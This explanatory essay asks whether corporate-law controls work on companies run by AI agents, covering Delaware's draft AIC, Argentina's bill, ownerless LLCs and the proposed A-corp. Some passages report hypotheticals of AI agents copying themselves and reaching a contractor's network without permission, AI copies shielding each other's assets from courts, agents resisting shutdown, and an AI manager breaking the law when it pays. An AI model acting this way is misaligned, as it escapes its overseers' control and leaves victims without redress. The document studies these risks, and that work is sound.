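# Whether corporate law's controls work on companies run by AI agents

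## The controls of corporate law and what each one acts on

Corporate law governs how people form companies, run them, do business with them and close them down. It allows investors to put money into a business without risking everything else they own. In return, it places controls on the people in charge. They owe duties of loyalty and care, the company may have to keep a minimum of funds, someone must be available to receive lawsuits, and a court can in some cases make the owners pay or dissolve the company. Legislators and judges developed these controls for companies run by humans.

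Software may soon take that place. An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. An AI-run company is a legal entity whose business an AI agent manages, whether or not a human owns it. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), still a draft, would create one kind of AI-run company. Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for another kind in May 2026, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). Whether the existing controls would work on such companies depends on what each one acts on. Some act on a person who has money, a career or liberty to lose.

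### A company and the people around it

The law treats a company as a person that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, trace these powers to a pool of assets that belongs to the company and is separate from its owners' personal assets. Two rules protect this pool. The company's creditors have first claim on it, ahead of the owners' personal creditors. And shareholders cannot withdraw a share of the assets at will, nor can their personal creditors seize one, so one investor's debts do not break up a working business. A lender or supplier can therefore judge the company by its own assets, without investigating its owners.

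Limited liability protects the owners' personal assets, which are on the other side of the same partition. Owners can lose what they put into the company but do not owe its debts. Scherer (2016) recounts in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* that a plaintiff who won a case against a medieval business could go after everything its owners had. People therefore seldom invested in a business they could not closely control, and large ventures struggled to raise money. English law made limited liability a standard feature of companies only in the mid-nineteenth century, and California held shareholders personally liable for corporate debts until 1931.

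Limited liability is easier to defend against some creditors than against others. A bank that lends to a company with thin assets can charge more interest, ask for collateral or decline to lend. Someone whose house burns down because of the company's product had no opportunity to adjust the terms. Armour and colleagues argue that the good reasons for limited liability in contracts generally do not extend to such victims, and they doubt that limited liability towards them has any social value. A company with too few assets to pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and the victim bears the shortfall.

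People stand in different relations to a company, and the controls treat them differently:

- An owner has a right to the profits and usually the last word on who runs the business. Owners of a corporation are its shareholders; owners of a limited liability company, a more flexible form common among small firms, are its members.
- A director sits on the board, which shareholders elect. The board hires the senior officers, monitors them and approves the larger decisions.
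- A manager runs the business from day to day. In a large corporation that means the officers, while in a small firm it may be the owner.
- A creditor is anyone to whom the company owes money, including unpaid employees, suppliers and customers. An accident victim who wins a judgment becomes one too.

Owners, directors, officers and managers are insiders, meaning the company's conduct depends on their decisions. One person can fill several of these roles, and in many small companies one person fills all of them.

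### The agency problem

An agency problem arises whenever one party's welfare depends on what another party does. Economists call the dependent party the principal and the other the agent. "Agent" here means any person or firm in that position, not specifically an AI agent or one of the registered agents described below. *Agency Problems, Legal Strategies, and Enforcement* (Armour, Hansmann and Kraakman, 2009) attributes the difficulty to unequal information. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, so the principal cannot easily check that the agent has done what it promised. A manager can slack, or steer contracts to a relative's firm at an inflated price, and owners who want to prevent this have to spend money on monitoring.

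Companies generate three conflicts of this kind. Managers may serve themselves at the owners' expense. Controlling shareholders may exploit minority shareholders. The company and its owners may take advantage of outsiders such as lenders, workers and customers. A company with a single owner has no minority shareholders, so only the first and third conflicts remain.

Much of corporate law developed in response to these conflicts, partly because both sides gain when the law limits them. A rule that stops companies from cheating lenders lowers the interest rate that honest companies pay. A rule against insider trading by managers raises the salary that shareholders are willing to offer. Some scholars argue that every part of corporate law should aim to reduce the costs of agency problems, a view that *Principal Costs*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, challenges. On either view, a control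 has to change what somebody does, and corporate law mostly tries to do this by changing what insiders stand to gain or lose.

Corporate law relies on both the strong pull of financial rewards and what Armour and colleagues call the "low-powered" incentives of conscience, pride and reputation. It can tie a manager's pay to the owners' returns. It can also hand a suspicious transaction to an independent director who has no stake in the deal, on the theory that such a person will act decently once the temptation is gone. Armour and colleagues add that, for most people in most circumstances, moral norms govern behaviour more than money does. A legal system that relies on conscience and shame assumes that whoever runs the company can feel them. Kolt (2026) similarly observes in *Governing AI Agents* that the economic theory of agency and the common law of agency both developed around human beings.

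### What is different about an AI agent

The AI agents that Kolt describes use a language model to break a large goal into smaller tasks, store and retrieve information, and call outside software to search, send messages or make payments. Such an agent might run an online shop by choosing stock, setting prices and answering complaints. The Delaware General Assembly draft similarly defines an AI agent as software that pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". An owner may therefore learn of a decision only after it has had consequences.

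Anyone who holds an AI system's files can copy it, and this is the most awkward fact about such software for corporate law. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AI systems can also split and merge. In their imaginary case, a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and brings in software from other firms. Three months later federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and nobody can say which one authorised the connection. Dismissal removes an identifiable human manager and damages that person's career, but an identical copy of a dismissed AI system may still be working at another company.

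An AI agent can own property only if the law allows it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. As Kolt notes, it qualifies this with the words "at present", and some scholars already dispute this treatment. For now, an AI manager has no savings to pay damages with. The cash it handles belongs to the company, so a fine on the company leaves less for its creditors and owner. Proposals for AI-run companies mostly keep this arrangement. In the one described in PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026), the company owns property and answers lawsuits, and the software directs the company.

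A court cannot imprison an AI agent, because it has no body to confine and switching off one copy does nothing to the others. Kolt doubts that fines, confinement or disgrace would deter software that does not by default value money, freedom or reputation. Arbel and colleagues, however, expect an agent that needs resources for its goals to respond when the law threatens those resources.

### Five tools

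Corporate law has many controls. Five of them cover most of a company's life, from its entry in a register to its end.

- A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone whose interests one controls. A director who breaks it may have to make good the loss or give up the profit.
- A capital requirement is a rule that a company must hold a minimum of its own assets to meet its obligations. It limits how far owners can run a risky business on other people's money.
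- Veil piercing is a court's decision to make owners pay a company's debts despite limited liability. Courts keep it for unusual misconduct, such as using the company to commit a fraud.
- A registered agent is a person or firm whom a company names in a public register to receive lawsuits and official notices. A plaintiff who delivers papers there does not have to hunt for the people in charge.
- Dissolution is the legal ending of a company, followed by payment of its debts and distribution of what remains. Owners can choose it, and in some circumstances a court or public official can impose it.

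### Three ways a tool can work

One way corporate law controls insiders is by threatening them with loss. Kolt cites the view that, beneath the moral language, the core of fiduciary duty is deterrence, and directors behave because a court may later hold them liable. They could lose money, a professional licence, their reputation or, if the conduct is criminal, their liberty. A threat costs little to enforce while it works, since most directors never go to court. It has no effect if the decision-maker has nothing a court can take away or does not consider the possible loss.

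A control can also keep assets available for victims. This works even if the threat of liability deters nobody, because money that is in the company when the harm occurs can go to the people it hurt, whether the manager was careless, unlucky or indifferent. The amount has to be large enough and has to stay in the company, so corporation statutes combine minimum capital with restrictions on dividends, which stop owners from taking the money out.

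The remaining way is to control whether courts, registries and banks recognise the company. A company exists because a public register lists it, collects its debts because courts hear its claims, and pays suppliers because a bank carries its account. An official or a bank that withholds recognition can stop much of the company's business without knowing what anyone inside it wants. Armour and colleagues describe a related method, "gatekeeper control", in which the law makes accountants and lawyers answer for the transactions that need their participation. These methods work only to the extent that the company needs these institutions and professionals, so withholding recognition has less effect on a business that can take payment and buy supplies without a bank or a court.

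Several of the tools work in more than one way. This is how they divide in an ordinary company with human insiders:

| Tool | What it acts on | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | Directors, officers and managers | Threat of loss |
| Capital requirement | The company's assets | Assets for victims |
| Veil piercing | The owner | Threat of loss; adds the owner's wealth to the assets for victims |
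| Registered agent | The person or firm in the register | Recognition, by giving courts a way to reach the company |
| Dissolution | The company's legal existence | Recognition; releases remaining assets to creditors |

The table leaves out the people who operate each tool. A capital requirement makes a company hold assets, but somebody has to report the balance, and the law usually keeps that report truthful by threatening to punish whoever signs a false one. A tool that seems to need no human insider may therefore depend on one indirectly.

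### Four questions to put to each tool

A drafter or judge can check any of these tools against an AI-run company by asking:

1. Whom does it act on?
2. What must that person have for it to work?
3. Does an AI-run company supply it?
4. What would show that the tool had failed?

An audit is not one of the five tools, but it illustrates how the questions apply. It acts on the accounting firm that approves the company's financial statements. To be honest, the firm must value its reputation more than any one client's fees and be independent enough to refuse approval. Armour and colleagues warn that lucrative consulting contracts with the same client can compromise that independence. An AI-run company can hire the same accountants as any other company, so the reputation at stake is the accounting firm's, and an AI manager's indifference to disgrace matters less. The company must supply records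 that the accountants can check. The sign of failure would be a clean audit opinion on accounts that list cash the company did not have.

The fourth question is the easiest to skip. If a control never produces a lawsuit, it may be deterring misconduct very well, or nobody may be able to find the defendant. Unless a drafter decides beforehand what failure would look like, it can be hard to tell the two cases apart for years.

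### The battery company

An imaginary company that sells refurbished batteries can illustrate what each control acts on. It has one owner, an AI agent as its manager, and $200,000 in cash.

A fire would cause $1 million of harm. Without safety tests, the chance of a fire is 2% a year. Tests costing $5,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%.

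## Deciding whether an AI agent may run a company, and who may own it

Before registering the battery company, its founder needs to know whether the law allows an AI agent to run it. Software already makes the daily decisions in some businesses. At Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI agent called Luna handles stock and prices and hires employees, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. How far the law separates making such decisions from holding a legal office depends on the type of company.

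### What existing law allows

Section 141(b) of title 8 of the Delaware Code requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The board can delegate a great deal, so an AI agent may choose suppliers and set prices. But at least one human has to sit on the board, and shareholders can sue that person for neglecting the job.

Statutes on limited liability companies are looser and leave most internal arrangements to the operating agreement, the contract that sets out how the company makes decisions and what its owners may do. Delaware's act lets another company serve as manager instead of a human, but the manager must be a "person", which software is not under present law. An operating agreement can get round this by leaving the owner formally in charge and obliging the company to do whatever the software decides.

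John Nay, who runs the software firm Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. He and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, repeat the point in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, an article promoting the state's proposal (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

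### Building a company with no owner

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, had taken the idea further in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). He argued that a founder could create an ownerless company, one with no human or corporate owner, under statutes already in force:

1. A human forms a limited liability company and becomes its only member.
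2. The human adopts an operating agreement that binds the company to act as a particular piece of software determines.
3. The human withdraws, and nobody takes the vacant place.

After this, the software is still not a legal person, but it controls a company that is. The software decides what property the company owns, which contracts it signs and which lawsuits it brings. If Bayern is right, software can have most of the practical benefits of legal personhood even though no legislature has voted to grant them.

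The obvious obstacle is that the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model text that many states have adopted, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. If the battery company's owner withdrew on 1 March, the company would dissolve on 30 May and could then only pay its debts and close.

On Bayern's reading of the uniform act, a founder can use the operating agreement to override the 90-day rule before leaving. The act lists the rules an agreement cannot change, and that list includes a court's power to dissolve a company but not the 90-day rule. Delaware's act also allows 90 days to find a new member, and it lets the agreement set a different period.

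Scherer disagrees in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Judges read a provision in light of the whole statute, and these statutes are written on the assumption that a company has members. An omission from a list is weak evidence that legislators meant to allow a company with no members. The uniform act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is hard to say what remains of the agreement after the last member leaves. Scherer's reading seems more likely to win in court.

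Winning in court would not settle the matter, for two reasons. An ordinary Delaware limited liability company does not have to name its owners in its public certificate, so the registry cannot tell that the 90 days have begun. Bayern also has a fallback that never triggers the time limit, in which the founder forms two companies, makes each the only member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, as the statute requires, but no human owns either. To prevent this, a rule would have to require that every company's chain of ownership lead to a human, not just that every company have an owner.

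Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software can lawfully control a company, but objects to the consequences. He expects such companies to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. His point about identity is better supported than this prediction. Software can trade under a company's name without suppliers ever learning that no human is in control. Governments, particularly in the United States, often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they could not identify the ones that software controls.

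### How one permissive state affects the others

A founder can choose the law that governs a company's internal affairs by choosing where to form it, even if the business operates elsewhere. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state that formed a company to relations among the company, its owners and its managers. Someone in Ohio can form a Delaware company by filing papers, without ever visiting Delaware, and Delaware law will decide who may manage it. If a single state allowed ownerless companies, those companies would do business with residents of other states too.

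The doctrine does not excuse a company from another state's safety rules, licences or consumer law. The Delaware General Assembly draft follows this division. Delaware law would govern an AIC's internal affairs and its owner's liability for its debts, but a contract could choose a different law, and another state's law could govern an injury claim where the usual choice-of-law principles require it.

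Suppose one of the battery company's products burns down a house in Ohio, causing $1 million in harm. Ohio law would probably determine whether the battery was defective and how much the company owes. But the company has only $200,000, and Delaware law, not Ohio's, would determine whether the owner has to pay any of the remaining $800,000.

LoPucki thinks competition between states makes the problem nearly impossible to solve. States earn fees from the companies they register, and companies can quickly register elsewhere, so a state that tightens its rules mostly loses business. Delaware gets about a third of its revenue, over $2 billion, from taxes and fees on more than two million companies, according to Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation.

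Laws on blockchain organisations show how quickly a small jurisdiction can move. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that holds funds and makes decisions through programs running on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. In 2021, Wyoming passed a statute that let a DAO register as a limited liability company. The original statute let a DAO choose to be managed by its members or by an algorithm, provided someone could still update the code. A DAO that approved no proposal and took no action for a year would dissolve. The Marshall Islands passed its own act in 2022, open to organisations whose participants live elsewhere.

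These blockchain laws are only a loose precedent for AI-run companies, because a typical DAO has many members who vote, and its code carries out the result without forming plans of its own. Quinn points out that Delaware's proposal, unlike those laws, specifically allows AI agents to be managers.

### Delaware's draft

The proposal grew out of House Joint Resolution 7. After the General Assembly passed the resolution, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to design a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which firms test something new under supervision with some rules lifted. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger, was the proposal's principal drafter. The text dated 2 June 2026 has two parts, one setting up the sandbox and the other creating the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

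An AIC would have one owner and an AI agent as its manager, and could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. The owner would have to keep it adequately funded. Beyond that, the owner would be liable for its debts only in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business outside its stated purpose. The draft counts the AI agent as a legal "person" only where the statute refers to the manager, which removes the obstacle in the existing law on limited liability companies.

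The draft also blocks the simple form of Bayern's route. An AIC with no members dissolves immediately, with no 90-day grace period, and the operating agreement cannot change this.

The two chapters differ on who may own an AIC. The chapter on AICs allows the owner to be a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company. The sandbox chapter, which prevails over it, accepts applications only from Delaware entities, a term that excludes individuals, and makes the successful applicant the AIC's owner. As long as an AIC can be set up only through the sandbox, the battery company's founder would have to form an ordinary Delaware company to own the AIC. A fire victim would then face two layers of limited liability. The intermediate company would have to prove, as the applicant, that it has adequate funds of its own, but the duty to top up the AIC's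 funds would fall on that company, not the founder.

The draft bars an AIC from owning another AIC, presumably to prevent chains of software-run companies, but the bar covers only direct ownership. The text would still let an AIC own an ordinary limited liability company that owns a second AIC. It would also let an AIC acquire the company that owns it, which would reproduce Bayern's loop. The approving committee could refuse such a structure if it appeared in an application. But if ownership changed later, one level above the AIC, the draft would not require anyone to amend the public certificate. Requiring every application to trace ownership to a named human, and a new filing whenever a link in that chain changes, would close most of this gap.

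#### Admission and supervision

A committee with ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit. The Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the state's Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission would be members by virtue of their posts. The Governor would appoint two Delaware lawyers and two people with experience of AI, and the Secretary of State would choose the other two members. These six appointees would serve at the pleasure of the Governor or the Secretary of State, and six votes would be enough to approve an application.

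The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, and nobody could appeal. To approve an application, it would have to find that the applicant understands what it is testing and can monitor it, stop it and protect business partners if it fails. An applicant could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but an agency that administers a rule could veto an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection law would apply in full.

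An AIC in the sandbox may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, not an individual, so the battery company could sell to shops but not directly to households. Before dealing with a shop, it would have to disclose that the test is temporary and that Delaware does not endorse it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez present this disclosure as a real protection because counterparties know what they are dealing with. But a family that buys the battery from the shop gets no such notice, even though the fire would happen in their house.

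#### The timetable

Each test could last up to 24 months within a 30-month programme, so a company would need its registration number in the first six months to use the full period. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment. If officials took the full six months the draft allows for starting the programme, the programme and the Act would end at the same time.

The committee's final report is due up to six months after the last test period ends, so it could appear after the Act has lapsed. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the programme would leave legislators a full record for deciding what to do next, but a legislature that wanted to extend the Act without a break might have to vote before the final report arrived. Interim reports are optional. The draft also exempts what applicants submit from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders would learn of a failed test mainly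 through lawsuits or whatever the committee chose to publish. A simple fix would be to require interim reports and have each one state the number of accidents and unpaid claims.

#### Motives and present status

Patibanda-Sanchez, who would chair the committee that admits applicants, told the AI Commission in June that a new type of company, the AIC, would be a huge benefit to the state's revenue. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so 20,000 of them would bring in $20 million, about 1% of what Delaware already collects from companies. The revenue would matter only if there were a great many AICs. That could happen if software forms companies as easily as it copies itself, but supervising them would then be hardest.

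The draft has met resistance in Washington. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Founders could not avoid a federal statute by registering in a different state. Comer's inquiry may not last, because Robert Garcia, a Democrat, is due to take over the committee, according to Sprunt's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026).

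As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. The bill needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

### Argentina's proposal

Argentina's government started from a more permissive position. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that existing law does not provide for a company without persons, whether humans or legal entities that humans represent. The bill that the government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026 would let a company with no employees do business through AI agents or other autonomous systems. Such a company would have to include "Automated" in its name, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the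 law firm Marval.

The bill's provision on automation removes a company's workforce but not its shareholders, and Marval's summary refers to shareholders and partners throughout. Other parts of the bill would make ownership harder to trace, though. Any type of company could have a single owner, and one single-owner company could own another, whereas Delaware's draft at least bars an AIC from directly owning another AIC. Registries could not issue rules that restrict or add conditions to what the law allows, so a registrar who noticed a loop of companies owning each other might have no power to refuse it.

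The minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. Critics raised concerns about liability, state control and money laundering, as Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. The committee debate stalled, then resumed in August, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Senado*. *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (iProfesional, 2026) reported that the government backed down on 19 August and that companies using AI would have to name a responsible person.

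It is unclear how firm that retreat is. More than a month later, Pessarini (2026), in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, still described the bill as allowing non-human corporations, and quoted experts who called it a leap into the void. A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would require a responsible human from the start. SIMOSO is not the government's bill, but the two are easy to confuse because both use the term "automated company".

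### State bans on AI personhood

Some American states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of "person" in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

As written, none of these laws applies to an ordinary company run by software. The company is the legal person, and it was one before anyone connected it to an AI agent. North Dakota's definition may stop an AI agent from serving as manager where the statute requires a "person", but a founder could keep the title and bind the company by agreement to follow the software. An AIC from Delaware would probably avoid Utah's law in the same way, although the clause that treats its manager as a "person" gives a Utah official something to object to.

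To reach companies run by AI agents, a ban would have to name the jobs that AI may not hold. House Bill 469, which an Ohio legislator introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Even that wording covers an AI system that holds one of these titles more clearly than one that does the same work without the title.

### Ban, compulsory owner or no owner

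A legislature has three broad choices: ban AI managers, allow them but require every company to have an owner, or allow companies with no owner. Each fails differently, and a drafter can decide in advance what evidence of failure to look for.

| Choice | How it fails | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI managers | A human takes the title and approves whatever the software proposes | One person holds office in hundreds of companies, or approves complex contracts within seconds |
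| Compulsory owner | The owner is an empty company, or part of a loop | Nobody can trace the registered owner to a human or to a firm with assets |
| Ownerless company | Nobody has a reason to correct or close the company | The company goes on trading while court judgments against it remain unpaid |

A ban on AI agents running companies keeps a human in the role that fiduciary duties and criminal penalties were designed for. It needs no new type of company and no committee. But it does not put more money in the company. The victim of the battery fire is $800,000 short whether a human or an AI agent runs the company, unless the human manager is personally at fault and can pay.

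Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would drive the activity offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. The strength of this argument depends on the business. A court can reach the warehouse, bank and shops that a firm needs to sell batteries in Ohio, but a firm that sells software for cryptocurrency needs none of them. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware subcommittee, argues that AI agents are already transacting and that it is unclear who is responsible when things go wrong. His example is Morgan Stanley, which he said gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms. This supports the claim that AI agents are at work in finance, but it is a poor example of missing accountability because an injured customer could sue Morgan Stanley.

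The case for ownerless companies is stronger than their reputation suggests. Charities have no owners, and they have been legal for centuries. Nobody can drain an ownerless company through dividends, so its earnings can build up for creditors. If the battery company made $60,000 a year and saved all of it, its cash would pass $1 million in the fourteenth year. But at a 2% annual risk, the chance of a fire within 14 years is about one in four, so the fund could well be too small when a victim needed it. The money also stays in the company only if the software doesn't spend it. A charity has human directors whom a state attorney general can take to court, but an ownerless company run by software has nobody who loses money when the software wastes it and nobody with the authority to replace the software.

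Requiring the company to have an owner gives someone a reason to watch the manager, because the owner wants the profits. It also gives a court someone it can order to contribute money or close the business. The drawback is that a person who may do very little gets limited liability. TechSpot reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called the liability protection in Delaware's draft excessively generous and poorly justified. Zeberkiewicz replies in effect that any limited liability company offers the same protection, and that this protection would attract firms to the sandbox.

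His reply points to a problem with the draft. If an ordinary limited liability company already gives the same protection, a founder who dislikes the AIC's funding and disclosure rules can form one and bind it to the software by agreement. The draft leaves this option open because it adds new chapters to the Delaware Code without changing the existing statute on limited liability companies. Only careful founders would then enter the sandbox. For a business that sells goods or services to the public, requiring an owner is the most defensible of the three choices, but the rule would have to cover every company that software runs in practice, whatever its type, and trace ownership to a human or a firm with its own assets.

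## Testing whether penalties influence an AI manager

Suppose a state lets an AI agent run the battery company. The company still has to obey ordinary law, including rules on testing, labelling and waste, which regulators usually enforce with fines. Lawmakers can take for granted that a human manager dislikes being fined, but expecting an AI manager to avoid fines is an assumption about how software behaves. Damages, fiduciary duties and the threat of dissolution rest partly on the same assumption.

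### The resource argument

Arbel and colleagues make the case that the assumption is sound. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI agents pursue goals. If someone asks an agent to organise a poetry reading, it picks a venue, draws up a guest list and tries something else when a plan fails. No human makes these decisions.
2. Goals need resources. Money, licences and electricity help with almost any task, and an agent without computing power cannot run at all.
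3. If the law takes resources away from an agent that breaks a rule, the agent becomes less able to reach its goal.
4. A competent agent will therefore count the possible loss as a cost and avoid breaches that cost more than they bring in.

AI safety researchers have long worried that software with almost any goal will try to acquire resources. Arbel and colleagues accept this and point out that the law can threaten an agent that needs resources.

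They do not think punishing the humans behind an AI agent is enough. When an employee of a large retailer commits a violent crime, the law can hold both the employee and the employer liable, because the employee knew about the crime in advance and could easily have prevented it. An AI agent is often in the same position as the employee. Its owner may have chosen it carefully and still have no practical way to check each decision.

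The fourth step is the weakest. The agent has to know the law, expect someone to enforce it, and have a goal that a later penalty would interfere with. A fine imposed after an agent's task has ended does not interfere with that task.

### The A-corp

A court can threaten an AI agent's resources only if it can find them and knows which agent depends on them. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It would be a legal person like other companies, and its founders would have to disclose its owners. A sale of the company would take effect only once a public register recorded it. Owners would have limited liability, although the proposal allows more veil piercing, or even unlimited liability, if experience shows a need.

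What most distinguishes an A-corp from an ordinary company is a digital certificate, which works much like the technology that lets a browser confirm it has reached a bank's real website:

- The AI manager receives a secret key, and a public registry stores a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature came from the A-corp.
- Whoever holds the master key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
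- The holder can issue tokens with narrower powers. One program might receive a token to read network settings, and another a token to buy goods worth up to $100.
- An action without a valid signature does not count as the company's action. An action with one binds the company, even if the program that signed had goals of its own.

An A-corp could not escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, as an ordinary company sometimes can, because the law would recognise no separate AI employee to blame. If the battery company's manager gave a purchasing program a token and the program bought dangerous cells, investigators could follow the signature from the program to the manager and from the company to its owner.

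#### Thin and thick identity

The certificate addresses two identification problems. Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" for the link between an AI agent's action and a human who may have to answer for it. Banks make a similar link when they verify their customers' identities. "Thick identity" means identifying the AI agent itself, as a lasting group of programs that share a coherent set of goals. Without it, a penalty may fall on software that had nothing to do with the harm.

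They illustrate thick identity with imaginary identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, so the law needs to tell them apart. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and transfer her own assets to Betty before a court can seize them. The law then has to treat the twins as one and punish both.

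Two copies of a model may compete if they have different instructions, and programs from different developers may pursue the same goal. Whether AI programs act as one party or several therefore depends on their goals, which a court cannot observe.

Arbel and colleagues argue that an A-corp would settle the boundary without anyone observing the goals. An AI manager that gives broad powers to a program with different goals risks losing the company's money, and it would have no legal remedy. They imagine two copies of a model, one with the task of booking a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second research taxi prices but not buy tickets, then give it more powers as trust grows.

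Some managers will misjudge whom to trust. Competition then eliminates companies whose programs work against each other, because they run out of money and can no longer pay for computing power. The surviving companies would each behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and such an agent can respond to a fine.

Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents that act in public to do so through A-corps, and require the businesses those agents deal with to verify this. They would not leave registration up to the agents or the people who deploy them, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-run vehicle never had a chance to check its credentials, and a money launderer prefers a partner without any. LoPucki expects software-run companies to prosper in crime, but Arbel and colleagues expect registered ones to help the law prevent it.

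### When breaking the law pays

An AI manager that responds perfectly to penalties may still break the law. Suppose the battery company can earn $60,000 by skipping a legal duty, with a 20% chance of being caught and fined $200,000.

- Expected fine: 20% × $200,000 = $40,000
- Expected gain from the breach: $60,000 − $40,000 = $20,000

A manager that cares only about expected profit will skip the duty. A fine would have to exceed $300,000 to make the breach unprofitable, since 20% of $300,000 is $60,000, but the company has only $200,000. A fine of $3 million therefore costs it no more than a fine of $200,000. If the regulator could also recover the $60,000 that the breach earned, the expected loss would rise to 20% of $260,000, or $52,000, and the breach would still be profitable. More inspections would help, because with the $200,000 fine the breach stops being profitable once the chance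 of being caught passes 30%.

In a company run by humans, personal penalties can close this gap. Suppose a human owned and ran the battery company and would also go to prison if caught. The breach would no longer be profitable if the owner would pay more than $100,000 to avoid prison, because a 20% chance of that loss adds more than $20,000 to the expected cost. Most people with the money would pay far more. An AI manager faces no equivalent penalty. Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre point out that a company run entirely by AI, which they call a machine corporation or M-corp, weighs fines but never prison.

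Arbel and colleagues could answer that a $200,000 fine would close the company as well as take its cash, so the AI manager would lose whatever it could have achieved by keeping the company open. By the same arithmetic, a manager that valued the company's survival at more than $100,000, on top of its cash, would obey the law. The resource argument is therefore most convincing for an agent with long-term goals that depend on one company. It is much less convincing for an agent with a profit target for this year, or one that expects a sister company (a separate company under the same owner or software) to carry on its work.

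Competition does not solve this problem and could make it worse. It may well favor companies with coherent goals, but it favors law-abiding ones only where breaking the law loses money. Suppose 100 identical battery companies all skip the duty and together earn an extra $6 million. About 20 get caught and lose $200,000 each, a total of $4 million. Whoever controls all 100 comes out $2 million ahead of a rival whose companies obey the law, and can use that money to set up more companies.

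### Kolt's three limits

The calculation assumes that an AI manager weighs fines. Kolt doubts that it will, and examines incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual methods of controlling an agent.

Bonuses and penalties work on a human agent's self-interest, which software may lack. A developer could build an AI agent that cares about its own money, but Kolt, citing the philosopher Matthew Oliver, notes that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also have nothing to do with motivation. If a customer service agent misstates the refund policy because it can't handle an unfamiliar case, threatening it with a penalty won't make it more competent.

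AI agents are hard to monitor because they make many decisions quickly, and because it is difficult to judge whether a business decision was sound. Owners use AI agents to avoid doing the work themselves, so checking every decision would defeat the purpose. They could use other AI systems as monitors, but those can fail in similar ways, and people who trust them may stop checking for themselves. However, developers can make AI agents record everything they do, which helps to prove a breach afterwards.

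The simplest penalty to enforce is to stop using the agent. That can be expensive for a business that depends on it, and some agents may resist. Kolt warns that building agents to value their own freedom, so that confinement would deter them, could encourage them to resist being switched off.

The resource argument avoids part of this criticism because it only requires that an AI manager need money to do its job, not that it want money for itself. But the manager's goals may still differ from its owner's, and then every dividend the owner takes is money the manager cannot use. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that such an owner might take all the assets and close the company. They suggest that an owner might instead pay a successful AI manager a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the company's money on its own goals. Like a human employee's salary, this would give the manager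 something to lose, but it would also fund goals the owner does not share.

### Whether only humans respond to legal incentives

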